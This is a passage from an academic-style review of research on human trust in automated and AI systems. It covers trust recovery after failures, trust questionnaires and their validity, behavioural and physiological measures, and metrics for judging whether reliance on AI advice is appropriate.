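| Ambivalent | 59.2% | Carried over about equally in good and bad periods |
| Pessimistic | 32.6% | Quick to lose, slow to gain |
| Optimistic | 8.2% | Quick to gain, slow to lose |

These shares fit 29, 16 and 4 people out of 49, not 51, so the optimistic pattern probably rests on four people. The rule that failures weigh more held even for the ambivalent majority. In the model for that group, the coefficient on performance was 24.2 in bad periods and 8.9 in good ones. For all participants together, the difference was much smaller, at 13.6 against 11.1. The evidence supports the rule as a tendency, but not a fixed ratio such as the 2.5 in the worked example.

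Similar labels in these studies describe different behavior. A pessimist in the search task reacts to what the robots do, whereas a disbeliever in the drone task hardly reacts. Chung and Yang also mention studies that found only two types, such as "confident" and "skeptical" users of an automated vehicle. The number of types depends partly on what researchers group people by and how many participants they have. Williams and colleagues stopped at three because a fourth group would have contained only one person.

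People may also change type over time. Williams and colleagues fitted their models to each participant's first full session and tested them on the second. The pessimistic and optimistic group models had smaller maximum errors than the models fitted to individuals. Williams and colleagues attribute this to people responding differently in the two sessions, so the individual models captured quirks that did not last. Designers who adapt a system to its user's type after a short introduction may therefore misjudge how that user will respond later.

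### Recovery after a failure

In the Beta model, only successes can repair trust, and high trust takes longer to restore than low trust. With the weights used above, a person whose trust is at 0.50 needs three successes to make up for one failure, while a person at 0.80 needs ten.

Trust recovered faster in two driving-simulator experiments that psychologists at Ulm University in Germany published in 2019. In the first, 31 people played Tetris on a tablet while their simulated car drove itself along a motorway and overtook other vehicles. Each time it overtook, they rated their trust on a seven-point scale. For about half of them, the automation malfunctioned midway through the drive, and the car gave a warning, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road.

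Average trust in that group fell from 5.69 to 5.06. It recovered to 5.74 after the next successful manoeuvre and reached 5.99 by the end of the main drive, compared with 5.72 in the group that had seen no malfunction. This final difference was not statistically significant. But with 15 or 16 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, so it can't rule out a smaller lasting effect.

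The malfunction was also mild. The car detected the problem and stopped safely, in a simulator where nobody could get hurt. Some participants may have taken this as evidence that the car could handle its own faults. The result is therefore weak evidence that trust would recover in the same way after a crash or a near miss.

The second experiment, with 47 people, tested whether an advance explanation would help. Before the drive, half the participants learned that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could interfere with the sensors and trigger a safety stop. They also experienced such a stop in practice. When the malfunction occurred, trust among the informed drivers fell only slightly, from 5.75 to 5.67. Among the other drivers, it fell from 5.60 to 5.13 and then recovered to 5.55.

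Telling people about the weakness did not noticeably lower their initial trust, which should reassure companies that fear honesty will put customers off. The evidence that the warning prevents trust from falling after a malfunction is weaker. The two groups that experienced the malfunction had only 12 and 11 people. Trust fell significantly in just one of them, which is weaker evidence than a significant difference between the two changes would be. The informed drivers had also practised the stop as well as hearing the explanation, so either could have made the difference.

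Other researchers have studied what a system can do after it fails. Chung and Yang list apologies, expressions of regret, denials, explanations and promises among the strategies tested in experiments. Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues tested an apology with 30 students and a four-legged robot in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025). The robot fetched foam bricks for a wall in one task and counted the remaining bricks in the other. In each task it first succeeded and showed a happy face. Later it failed, showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Participants rated their trust out of 100 at each stage.

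| Task | After success | After failure | After apology | Share of lost trust regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching bricks | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 44% |
| Counting bricks | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 | 38% |

The experiment had no group in which the robot failed without apologising, so it can't show that the apology caused trust to recover. Trust might have risen anyway because participants' annoyance wore off, or because they could tell the researchers expected it to.

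The individual questions on the trust scale are more informative than the total. In the fetching task, ratings of how friendly and communicative the robot was recovered fully after the apology, while ratings of its competence recovered only in part. That is reasonable, because a sad face is no evidence that the robot will bring the right brick next time. But the overall score also rose, so anyone who looked only at that score could conclude that people had regained confidence in the robot's work.

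Trust repair is more likely to improve calibration when it gives people information about the system. An explanation can do this if it is true and helps them know when to expect the next failure. A promise to do better gives them little information until the system has performed again. An apology may help when one bad experience has pushed trust below the level the system's performance justifies. If the failure exposed a real weakness, trust ought to fall, and an apology that restores it makes misuse more likely.

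### Whether early failures cost more

Guo and Yang suggest that a first failure can lower trust substantially while a later one may not. In their model, this happens because the totals grow, but the order of events doesn't affect the final level of trust. For example, with nine successes, one failure, and the same weights and starting values as before, trust drops to 0.33 and then rises to 0.70 if the failure comes first, whereas it rises to 0.82 and then drops to 0.70 if the failure comes last. The early failure does lower average trust over the ten trials, to 0.56 compared with 0.73 for the late failure.

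That holds only if the person sees all ten trials. In the drone experiments, participants saw the detector's results whether or not they had relied on it. Outside the laboratory, people who lose trust in a system can stop using it, and then they never see the successes that would have changed their minds. Suppose users give up as soon as their trust falls below 0.40. A user who sees the failure first leaves after one trial, with trust at 0.33, while a user who sees it last is still using the system after ten. Both have the same weights and the system is equally reliable, but the timing of the failure leads one of them to stop using it.

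Late events can lower trust too. The car in the first Ulm experiment also asked drivers to take over twice, once early in the drive and once near the end. Trust dipped after the first request and recovered. It fell again after the second and had not recovered in either group when the experiment ended. Participants rated their trust only once more after that, so they may have had too little time to regain it. It is also possible that people forgive one request but see a second as part of a pattern.

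## Measuring trust by questionnaire, behaviour and bodily signals

Most of what researchers know about how trust rises and falls comes from asking people to rate it. Since trust is an attitude, asking is the most direct way to measure it, but the answers depend on the questions, and stopping people to ask can disturb their work. Researchers therefore also infer trust from what people do and from bodily signals such as sweating. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) sorts existing measures into self-report, behavioural and physiological. Questionnaires are by far the most common. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications measuring trust in AI use them.

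### How researchers build and test a questionnaire

A trust questionnaire is a set of statements, called items, such as "I am confident in the system". People rate how much they agree with each one, often on a scale from 1 to 7, and researchers average the answers. Several items usually work better than one, because each item also measures something besides trust, and averaging partly cancels out these errors.

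Questionnaire developers ideally start from a definition of trust, write more items than they need, try them on a large group and drop the weak ones. They then check whether the items measure one thing or several by using factor analysis, which looks for groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. If people who call a system "dependable" also call it "reliable", but their answers about whether it is "deceptive" follow a different pattern, the questionnaire may contain two factors. Researchers use exploratory analysis to search the data for such groups and confirmatory analysis to test a grouping they specified beforehand.

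A questionnaire also has a reliability of its own, separate from that of the system people are rating. It usually means internal consistency, which researchers often report as Cronbach's alpha (α). For k items with equal variances and an average correlation of r with each other:

α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Twelve items with an average correlation of .57 give an α of .94, which is excellent by the usual standards. Three items need an average correlation of about .92 to reach an α of .97. A very high α on a short questionnaire can therefore mean that its items repeat nearly the same question, and it doesn't show that the question is about trust.

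*Trust in automated vehicles*, an article on how to assess trust in self-driving cars, treats validity as the main criterion for any measure. For evidence of validity, researchers check whether scores are higher for a good system than for a bad one, correlate with related measures, and predict what people do.

### The main questionnaires

Bonnie Muir's four questions come from early research on process control. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published their questionnaire in 2000. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) found it in 16 of the 96 papers reviewed, more than any other scale. Later alternatives include Moritz Körber's Trust in Automation scale and the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST). Among the newest studies, *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) used the Trust in AI Scale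 (TAIS), and *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) used the Human-Computer Trust Scale.

| Questionnaire | Items | What it asks about |
|---|---|---|
| Muir | 4 | How predictable the machine is, how far the operator can depend on it, how much faith they have that it will cope with new situations, and how much they trust it overall |
| Jian and colleagues | 12 | Five negative items, such as "The system is deceptive", and seven positive ones, such as "The system is dependable" |
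| Körber | 19 | The system's competence and predictability, familiarity with it, the developers' intentions, general propensity to trust, and trust itself ("I trust the system") |
| TOAST | 9 | Whether the person understands the system, including its limitations, and whether it performs well, for example consistently |
| TAIS | 30 | Six subscales covering, among other things, ability, integrity, transparency and vigilance |
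| Human-Computer Trust Scale | 9 | Competence, benevolence, perceived risk, and whether legal or technical safeguards protect the user |

Some of these items measure something other than trust. A person could score highly for understanding on TOAST because they know exactly how often the system fails. The Jian scale includes "I am familiar with the system", but people can be familiar with a system they don't trust. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), McGrath, Lack and colleagues found that answers to this item correlated only .33 to .39 with the total score, compared with .84 to .91 for "I can trust the system".

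Questionnaires can also mix different definitions of trust. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, a 2026 study of brain responses, notes that many measure trust as both an attitude and an intention. Körber's definition combines the two, describing trust as a user's attitude "to be willing to be vulnerable" to the system's actions. *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), the HRI Scale Database's assessment of Körber's scale, gives it a quality rating of 62%. The reviewers accepted that the scale had a definition of trust and an explanation of how its items were developed, but judged that the final items did not capture trust as defined.

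The database's expert review of the Jian scale (2025) raises a more basic problem. Jian and colleagues tested single words, but the finished scale consists of statements. They did not report how they turned the words into statements, and it is unclear whether they tested the statements. The evidence for the scale therefore comes from later studies.

Questionnaires about AI often ask whether it means well. In *Understanding dimensions of trust in AI through quantitative cognition*, for example, people rated the statement "Smart (AI) technology cares about our well-being". The statement is about AI in general, so the ratings can't show whether someone trusts a hospital robot in corridors but not in lifts.

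Even a questionnaire about one particular system may not reflect what people have just seen it do. Ventura and colleagues showed 418 people in the UK an AI system's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Participants saw different sets of cases, in which the AI made different mistakes. The set they saw explained 6.4% of the variance in their case-by-case trust ratings but only 0.2% of the variance in their TAIS scores afterwards, even though the TAIS had an internal consistency of .93.

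Scores are also hard to interpret. Beltrão and colleagues asked 711 people about facial recognition by the police and 227 about paying by facial recognition. Participants completed the Human-Computer Trust Scale and also described their trust by choosing one of seven levels, from complete trust to complete distrust. In the smaller study, some neighbouring levels had scores too similar to tell apart, so the researchers merged the seven levels into four. The resulting bands help interpret a score, but they are based on people's descriptions of their own trust, and neither study compared that trust with how well a system worked.

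### Is distrust the opposite of trust?

Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale because ratings of the two correlated at −.95 to −.96. On that view, researchers can reverse-score the five negative items and average all 12. If trust and distrust are separate, that average can hide important differences.

Someone who knows nothing about a chatbot can get almost the same average trust score as someone who knows what to use it for. Suppose a newcomer has no reason to trust or distrust the chatbot and marks 2 out of 7 on every item. An experienced user trusts it to write poems but not to find scientific references, and marks 5 on the trust items and 6 on the distrust items. With the distrust items reversed, the newcomer's average is 3.7 and the experienced user's is 3.8.

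Scharowski and colleagues tested the two views with 1,485 people in the US. Each participant watched one video of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, and completed the Jian scale after each. One system behaved well and the other badly. The bad chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the bad car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian.

The researchers then compared a one-factor model with a two-factor model. They used three indices of how closely each model reproduced the correlations in the data:

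| Index | Good fit | One factor | Trust and distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA | below .06 | .157 | .103 |
| SRMR | .08 or lower | .085 | .051 |
| CFI | .95 or higher | .887 | .952 |

The two-factor model fits better, but it still misses the threshold for RMSEA. Trust and distrust correlated at −.70, much more weakly than in the original study. This correlation is partly due to the contrast between the good and bad systems, which pushed the two ratings in opposite directions. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations suggests a correlation of about −.5 among people who watched the same video. Positive feelings correlated at .41 with trust but only −.17 with distrust. If trust and distrust were exact opposites, these two correlations should be about the same size.

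McGrath and colleagues also found two factors in a pair of studies with 270 people each. One item, "I am wary of the system", belonged about equally to both, perhaps because a sensible person can be wary of a system they trust.

A simpler explanation is that the answers split into two groups because of how the items are worded. Every distrust item on the Jian scale is negative and every trust item is positive. Some people tend to agree with whatever they read, and some misread negative statements, so the split could appear even if people had only one attitude. Both teams acknowledge this. A better test would add items such as "I do not trust the system". If answers to these correlated more strongly with answers to "The system is deceptive", the split would probably come from negative wording. If they correlated more strongly with answers to the trust items, the case for a separate attitude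 of distrust would be stronger.

Scharowski and colleagues advise researchers to report separate scores for trust and distrust and never to combine them. McGrath and colleagues use a single score, partly because the full scale has a high α. But a high α doesn't show whether the items form one group or two, since 12 items with an average correlation of .50 have an α of .92 in either case. Reporting both scores is safer, because readers can still average them but couldn't recover them from a single score.

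### Biased answers and altered items

The Jian scale's standard order puts all five negative items first. Question order can affect the answers. For example, reading about deception and harm first may make people more suspicious of the system, or may lead them to defend it. Shuffling the items for each person spreads such effects across the scale.

Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, found that the original version of the Jian scale skews answers towards positive ratings. This matters most when someone interprets a single score, such as taking 5 out of 7 as proof that users trust a product, and less when researchers compare two groups who filled out the same form, since the bias should affect both.

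Researchers also often change the items. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications do so, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which examines how researchers have used the Jian scale, warns that such changes can easily undermine a validated measure. Scharowski and colleagues made the same kind of substitution but, unlike most researchers, tested the altered version.

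### Short forms and single ratings

The Jian scale has twelve items, too many to ask after every decision, so McGrath and colleagues shortened it to three. These items cover how confident people are in the AI assistant, how reliable they find it and how far they can trust it. In each of two studies, about 180 people read a short story in which an AI assistant helped them choose a phone plan. Half received the short version of the scale and half received the full one.

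| What differed between the stories | Full scale: bad and good assistant | Short form: bad and good assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the recommended plan | 3.45 and 5.05 | 2.66 and 5.22 |
| Honesty about sponsored results | 3.19 and 4.79 | 2.92 and 5.30 |

The short form separated the good assistant from the bad one at least as well as the full scale. But none of its items mentions honesty, so a low score can't show whether someone doubts the assistant's ability or its motives. Its α of .97 also implies that the three items are nearly the same question.

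Together with background variables, the short form explained 85% to 88% of the differences in people's intention to follow the assistant's advice. This is far stronger than the usual link between trust and actual reliance, but there are reasons to discount it. McGrath and colleagues chose the three items partly because they correlated with intention in earlier studies. The intention questions, which included "I would follow the system's recommendation", were also very similar to the trust questions. Nobody in these studies had to rely on a real system, and McGrath and colleagues say future work should measure behaviour.

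Researchers who track trust from moment to moment usually ask for a single rating each time. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people marked their trust on a line after each of 40 memory trials. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, a review of 30 years of research, lists recall bias among the weaknesses of questionnaires. Frequent ratings avoid this bias, but they interrupt the task and may make people think more about trust.

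People may also interpret the question differently than researchers intend. For each skin lesion, Ventura and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted the AI's prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate it was. Their answers to the three questions correlated at .87 to .93. Participants seem to have treated all three as roughly the same question, about how good the prediction looked. A single trust rating may therefore reflect beliefs about accuracy more than the attitude researchers want to measure.

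### What behaviour can show

Behaviour is easier to record without disturbing people, and it matters most for safety. But the same action can follow from different attitudes, as in the evacuation experiment.

**Acceptance rate** is the share of a system's recommendations that match the person's final decisions. It includes cases in which the person would have made the same decision without the system, so someone who knows the job well and works with an accurate system will have a high acceptance rate even if they ignore the system.

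**Switching** avoids this problem. The person gives an answer, sees the advice and then gives a final answer, as in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*. Researchers count only the cases in which the first answer disagreed with the advice. Two invented users who each judge 100 cases show the difference:

| | User 1 | User 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First answer already matched the advice | 75 | 60 |
| Switched to the advice after disagreeing | 5 of 25 | 20 of 40 |
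| Acceptance rate | 80% | 80% |
| Switching rate | 20% | 50% |

User 2 gives the advice much more weight, but that may be because she has less confidence in herself. People may also switch to save effort, or because they think the experimenter wants them to. Asking for an answer first can also change the behaviour under study. Ventura and colleagues cite evidence that people over-rely on AI less when they have to commit to a judgement before seeing its advice, so switching rates may underestimate how much people rely on it in ordinary use.

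In a **takeover**, a person takes back control from a system, for example by grabbing the wheel of a self-driving car. A driver who does this often may distrust the car, but she may also enjoy driving, want to go faster or have seen a hazard that the car was about to handle. Takeovers that the car requested reveal little about trust, so researchers need to count them separately. A low number of takeovers doesn't prove that trust is high either, because a driver who is looking at her phone may not notice that she should intervene.

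**Checking** includes opening the raw data, repeating a calculation or testing code before using it. People check less when they trust a system more, but also when they are busy, when checking is difficult, or when they couldn't recognise a mistake. They may check a system they trust because their employer requires it or an error would be very expensive.

**Glances** at a display or the road are an easier form of checking, and cameras can record them continuously. But workload can change how often people look at a system even when their trust stays the same, as in the experiments Patton reviewed. A person can also look at a screen without taking in what it shows.

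Researchers sometimes use response speed to measure trust as well. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a 2024 review, reports that when a system automates one of several tasks, people usually respond faster on the others if they trust the system. But they would also respond faster if the other tasks were easier or if they had given up on the automated one.

Researchers can test most of these alternative explanations by keeping the workload constant, asking about self-confidence, and comparing what people do when checking is easy and when it is difficult. Wischnewski and colleagues found that combining questionnaires with behaviour was the most common approach in their sample. Even so, *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* points out that there may be no behaviour to record while a person and a system are not interacting. For example, a passenger in a self-driving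 car may do nothing for an hour.

### Brain activity, skin conductance and eye tracking

Sensors can keep recording during that hour. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures small voltage changes at the scalp. Other methods track blood flow in the brain, either in a large scanner (fMRI) or with light from a headset (fNIRS). Skin-conductance sensors detect sweating, which increases when a person is aroused, and eye trackers record where someone looks and for how long.

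Bodily signals such as skin conductance can reflect trust, but they also respond to other things. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* reports that lower conductance goes with higher trust, probably because people who trust a system are calmer and under less mental strain. People can also be calm for other reasons, and a driver who trusts her car may still sweat because of heavy traffic, a warm day or an argument on the phone.

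In the questionnaire results of Scharowski and colleagues, negative feelings correlated with distrust at .46, so the two shared about a fifth of their variance. If this holds outside the videos used in the study, even a sensor that measured negative emotion perfectly would leave about four-fifths of the differences in distrust unexplained.

Brain recordings have a similar problem. Scharowski and colleagues cite brain-imaging research that linked trust with areas involved in reward and prediction, and distrust with areas involved in strong emotion and the fear of loss. This fits the idea that trust and distrust are separate. But activity in the areas linked with distrust isn't necessarily a sign of distrust, since other worries could activate them too.

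To measure trust from bodily signals, researchers usually record people using a system, label each stretch of the recording as "trust" or "distrust", and train a classifier, a program that learns patterns separating the two. According to Guo and Yang, Hu and colleagues did this with EEG and skin conductance, while Lu and Sarter used how long people's eyes rested on one point and how far their gaze travelled across the screen. Lu later compared three kinds of classifier for the eye-tracking data.

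The labels limit what a classifier can learn. A classifier trained on people's ratings reproduces the faults in those ratings. If researchers instead label every period after a malfunction as "distrust", the classifier may learn to detect surprise. A disbeliever, whose trust is low whatever happens, would then appear to trust the system whenever it was working.

A classifier's accuracy should also be compared with the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. If people trust a system in 70% of trials, a program that always answers "trust" is right 70% of the time without using any sensor data. Bodily signals also differ between people, so if recordings from the same person appear in both the training and test data, the program can improve its test accuracy by learning that person's habits. A designer who wants to use the program on new people needs results from people who were not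 in the training data, and preferably from a different task, since a pattern of eye movements that indicates trust on one screen may not indicate it on another.

Few studies could provide such results. Wischnewski and colleagues describe physiological measures as rare in the 96 papers they reviewed, and found no field studies among them. Guo and Yang couldn't compare their model with the EEG or eye-tracking classifiers because their data included no such recordings. They also warn that sensors can be intrusive and sensitive to noise. For now, physiological measures are more useful for studying how people react to a system than for deciding whether a particular person trusts it.

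### Trust as a hidden state

Another approach treats trust as a hidden quantity that can be inferred from what people do. Xu and Dudek's Optimo model, published in 2015, estimates a person's trust in a robot from the robot's performance and the person's behaviour, such as stepping in to correct the robot. The model is a dynamic Bayesian network, so it updates its estimate of trust each time new evidence arrives.

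A much simpler version with two possible states, high and low trust, shows how this works. Suppose the model currently puts the chance that an operator's trust is high at 60%. From earlier data, it assumes that operators step in on 10% of trials when their trust is high and on 40% when it is low. If the operator now steps in, the chance that trust is high becomes:

(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.27

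If she leaves the robot alone, the estimate rises to 0.69. Intervening changes the estimate much more because it is less common. In the next trial, the model starts from the new estimate, adjusts it for how well the robot has just performed, and repeats the calculation.

This method needs no special sensors and can combine several weak signals. But its accuracy depends on its assumptions about behaviour. The model will wrongly lower its estimate of an operator's trust if she steps in because she wants to practise, and wrongly raise it if she is too busy to step in. Adding workload to the model would help, but only if researchers could measure that as well.

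Such models also still depend on asking people, since both Guo and Yang's model and Optimo learn from people's trust ratings. In Guo and Yang's drone test, the average error fell from 0.085 to 0.059 when participants rated their trust on every second trial instead of every 25th. Raising the number of ratings at the start from 10 to 40 helped less, reducing the error only from 0.072 to 0.068. Everyone did the same task, so the test gives no evidence that the model would work on a different one.

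### Comparing the methods

The best method depends on the purpose. A company comparing two versions of a product can use a full questionnaire after each trial period, while a researcher studying how trust recovers after a failure needs a measure that people can repeat within minutes.

| Method | What it captures | How often researchers can take it | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full questionnaire | Stated trust in the whole system, and distrust if scored separately | Before and after a session | Wording and order affect answers, and recent experience may hardly register |
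| Short form or single rating | Stated trust at one moment | After each task or trial | People may rate accuracy instead, and the question interrupts them |
| Acceptance rate | Agreement with the system's advice | At every decision | Includes cases where the person would have agreed anyway |
| Switching to the advice | Influence of the advice on the decision | At every decision that starts with the person's own answer | Low self-confidence looks like trust, and answering first changes behaviour |
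| Takeovers | Unwillingness to let the system continue | Whenever one occurs | Hazards, preference and inattention also affect the count |
| Checking and glances | Attention to the system's work | Continuously, with logs or cameras | Workload and the effort of checking also change it |
| Skin conductance | Arousal | Continuously | Anything stressful or physically demanding can raise it |
| Brain activity | Mental responses to the system or its errors | Continuously, or by averaging many similar events | The same activity can occur without any change in trust |
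| Hidden-state model | An estimate of trust from performance and behaviour | After every event | Wrong assumptions about why people act produce wrong estimates |

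## Scoring whether trust and reliance are appropriate

A trust score of 6 out of 7 is too high if the system fails at half its tasks, and may be too low if it almost never fails. A questionnaire measures only how much a person trusts the system, and a count of takeovers measures only how often they intervene. To judge whether that trust or reliance is appropriate, researchers also need a measure of what the system can do and a rule for comparing the two.

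### Three ways to compare trust with capability

In their 2023 survey, Wischnewski and colleagues found that researchers judge whether trust and reliance are appropriate in three ways. Most commonly, they have people use a reliable system and an unreliable one, and test whether people trust the reliable one more. Others calculate the correlation between trust and reliability. A third group works out how much an ideal user would rely on the system and measures how far people depart from that.

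Suppose three people each use three systems, which succeed at 60%, 75% and 90% of their tasks. Each person estimates how many tasks in 100 each system will complete.

| | 60% system | 75% system | 90% system | Correlation with reliability | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 60 | 75 | 90 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 85 | 90 | 95 | 1.00 | 15 too high |
| Person 3 | 30 | 60 | 90 | 1.00 | 15 too low |

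All three people trust the best system most and the worst system least, so all three would count as well calibrated in a comparison of reliable and unreliable systems. Yet person 2 expects 85 successes from a system that delivers 60. The comparison can't reveal this overtrust because it shows only which system people trust more, not whether their trust in each system matches its reliability.

Correlation has the same limitation, since it stays at 1.00 if someone adds 20 points to every estimate or compresses them all into a narrow range. A related measure, which Merritt and colleagues called trust sensitivity, is how much a person's trust changes when reliability changes. They warned that people with very high trust sensitivity may be overreacting. Person 3, for example, lowers their estimate by 60 points when reliability drops by 30.

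The average error does expose overtrust, but only because these people gave estimates on the same scale as reliability, which trust questionnaires don't use.

Measuring deviation from ideal reliance avoids this problem by comparing people's actual behaviour with the ideal behaviour. In an experiment by Jensen and colleagues, included in the survey, participants searched a set of images for dangerous vehicles. They could check each image themselves or delegate it to an automated aid, and they earned credit for speed and accuracy. Because the researchers knew how reliable the aid was, they could calculate how many images a participant should delegate. They scored a participant who delegated 18 images as overtrusting the aid and one who delegated only 10 as undertrusting it.

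Strictly, that score measures reliance rather than trust, since, as Wischnewski and colleagues point out, a participant may have delegated 18 images just to save work. Researchers have long mixed the two ideas. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) found no single agreed definition of appropriate trust. It traces an early definition of trust calibration, as the relation between a user's reliance and a system's reliability, to a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke. In that study, information about an expert system helped people judge how reliable it was but had little effect on whether they would take its advice. A researcher's verdict on the information would therefore have depended on whether they scored only beliefs or only behaviour.

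### What the 2023 survey covered

Wischnewski and colleagues started with more than 1,000 papers and kept 96. To qualify, a study had to measure trust, define or vary the system's ability, and match the two in some way. Studies showing only that people trusted a system more after an explanation did not qualify, because the extra trust can't be judged as deserved or undeserved without knowing how good the system was. Only 18 of the 96 papers measured how far behaviour departed from the ideal.

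The survey found 40 online studies and 61 laboratory studies, but no field studies. The laboratory studies averaged 72 participants. Of these, 29 explicitly recruited students and eight recruited experts, even though many of the tasks, such as screening baggage, are skilled work. Only two papers were about medicine. The researchers had come across other health papers, but many tried to increase trust regardless of what the system could do. The researchers suspect this is because people tend to undertrust automation in health care.

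The survey covers little research on chatbots and other generative AI because its literature search ended in November 2022. Its larger gap is the lack of fieldwork. A student in an experiment who loses a few points for trusting a bad aid has less reason to be careful than a baggage screener, and lacks the screener's months of experience with the aid.

### When relying is worth it

Anyone who measures deviation from ideal reliance has to say what the ideal is. Suppose a person can either let a system do a task or do it herself. Let p be the chance that the system succeeds. If it succeeds, she gains G compared with doing the task herself, and if it fails, she loses L compared with doing it herself. The expected benefit of relying is:

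p × G − (1 − p) × L

This is positive when p × (G + L) is greater than L, so she should rely on the system if:

p > L / (G + L)

A similar idea appears in research on trust between people. The sociologist James Coleman argued in 1990 that the decision to trust another person depends on the expected gain and loss (*A perceptional view of the Coleman model of trust*).

The nurses in the robot example sent the robot off alone if they expected it to succeed at least 80% of the time. That threshold would be right if a nurse saved 5 minutes of walking beside the robot when a trip succeeded and lost 20 minutes finding and freeing it when a trip failed, since 20 / (5 + 20) = 80%. The robot should then go alone along corridors, where it succeeds 98% of the time, but not into lifts, where it succeeds 70% of the time. If a failure took only 5 minutes to fix, the threshold would fall to 50% and the robot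 could use the lifts alone too. If it carried urgent blood samples and a failure did as much harm as losing 495 minutes, the threshold would rise to 99% and a nurse should accompany it everywhere.

A person can know exactly how reliable a system is and still rely on it wrongly because she has misjudged the consequences of a failure. Two people who trust a system equally can also both be right when one uses it and the other doesn't.

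The threshold can depend on the system's output. Suppose an inspector and an AI examine aircraft parts for cracks, and missing a crack is ten times as bad as an unnecessary repair. If the AI reports a crack that the inspector can't see, she should follow it if there is more than a 9% chance (1/11) that it is right. If it clears a part in which she has seen a crack, she should follow it only if there is more than a 91% chance (10/11) that it is right. Her overall rate of accepting the AI's advice would hide this difference.

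Calling someone complacent requires a standard for how much checking is enough, and the same reasoning gives one. If a check takes c minutes and always catches a failure in time, it is worth making before relying on the system when c is less than (1 − p) × L, the expected loss from not checking. Suppose a nurse can find out in one minute whether the robot will get through its next trip. She should check at the lifts, where the expected loss is 6 minutes, but not in the corridors, where it is 0.4 minutes. It would be unfair to call her complacent for skipping the check in the corridors.

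The formula is hard to use because it requires the chance of success for the task at hand, not the system's average, and gains and losses measured in the same unit. It also doesn't specify whose losses count. The nurse saves the walking time, but a patient may have to wait for the supplies.

### Two ratios for following advice

When a system gives advice, researchers can score each decision separately. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two ratios for this, based on the person's answers before and after seeing the AI's. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) restates the definitions, which in words are:

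- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases in which the person starts out wrong and the AI is right, the share in which the person ends up right.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases in which the person starts out right and the AI is wrong, the share in which the person ends up right.

Suppose a person and an AI each answer 100 yes-or-no questions alone, and the person gets 70 right and the AI 80. Both are right on 56 questions, only the AI on 24, only the person on 14, and neither on 6. The person then sees the AI's answers and can change her own. She switches to the AI's answer on 18 of the 24 questions that only it got right, and keeps her own on 7 of the 14 that only she got right. When the AI agrees with her, she always keeps her answer.

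| | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows the AI | 0 | 1 | 70 |
| Always follows the AI | 1 | 0 | 80 |
| This person | 18/24 = 0.75 | 7/14 = 0.50 | 56 + 18 + 7 = 81 |
| Ideal | 1 | 1 | 94 |

She gets only one more answer right than somebody who copies the AI every time, so their accuracy is almost the same, but the ratios show that they behave quite differently. This difference would matter if an update made the AI worse. Suppose that after the update there were 14 cases where only the AI was right and 24 where only she was. The copier's score would fall from 80 to 70, while hers would fall from 81 to about 78 if her ratios stayed the same.

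The two ratios have to be read together. Someone who follows the AI at random in 70% of disagreements will average a relative AI reliance of 0.70 and a relative self-reliance of 0.30. Whatever the percentage, random following gives ratios that add up to about 1. The person in the example has a total of 1.25, so she has some ability to tell good advice from bad. If an intervention raises one ratio and lowers the other by the same amount, it has only changed how often people follow the AI.

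If an AI is usually right, people can raise their overall score for appropriate reliance just by agreeing with it more, without getting better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice, found that adding explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but found no evidence that participants had become better at telling the two apart. When the AI was wrong, participants overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

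The ratios also use only some of the data. In the example, relative self-reliance is calculated from 14 of the 100 cases. With 20 questions in the same proportions, it would be calculated from about three, so one lucky answer could move a participant's score from 0.33 to 0.67. Researchers can pool many participants to get a stable average, but a ratio from one short session is a poor basis for judging an individual.

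Asking people how much they rely on an AI is no substitute for this record. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' reported reliance explained about 18% of the variance in how often they followed the AI's advice. That is a stronger link than in most of the studies Patton reviewed, but it doesn't show whether people were right to follow the advice.

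### Competing definitions of appropriate reliance

Researchers don't agree on which decisions count as appropriate. Raees and Papangelis found three views among the 22 studies in their review. Ten studies took the "traditional" view, in which a person should end up with the right answer whether or not the AI gave it. Ten used the ratios of Schemmer and colleagues. Two took a "dominance" view, based on whether the AI's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful.

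The 100 cases in the example fall into six patterns, which the three views label differently:

| Person's first answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Cases | Traditional view | Ratios | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 56 | Appropriate reliance | Not scored | Beneficial reliance |
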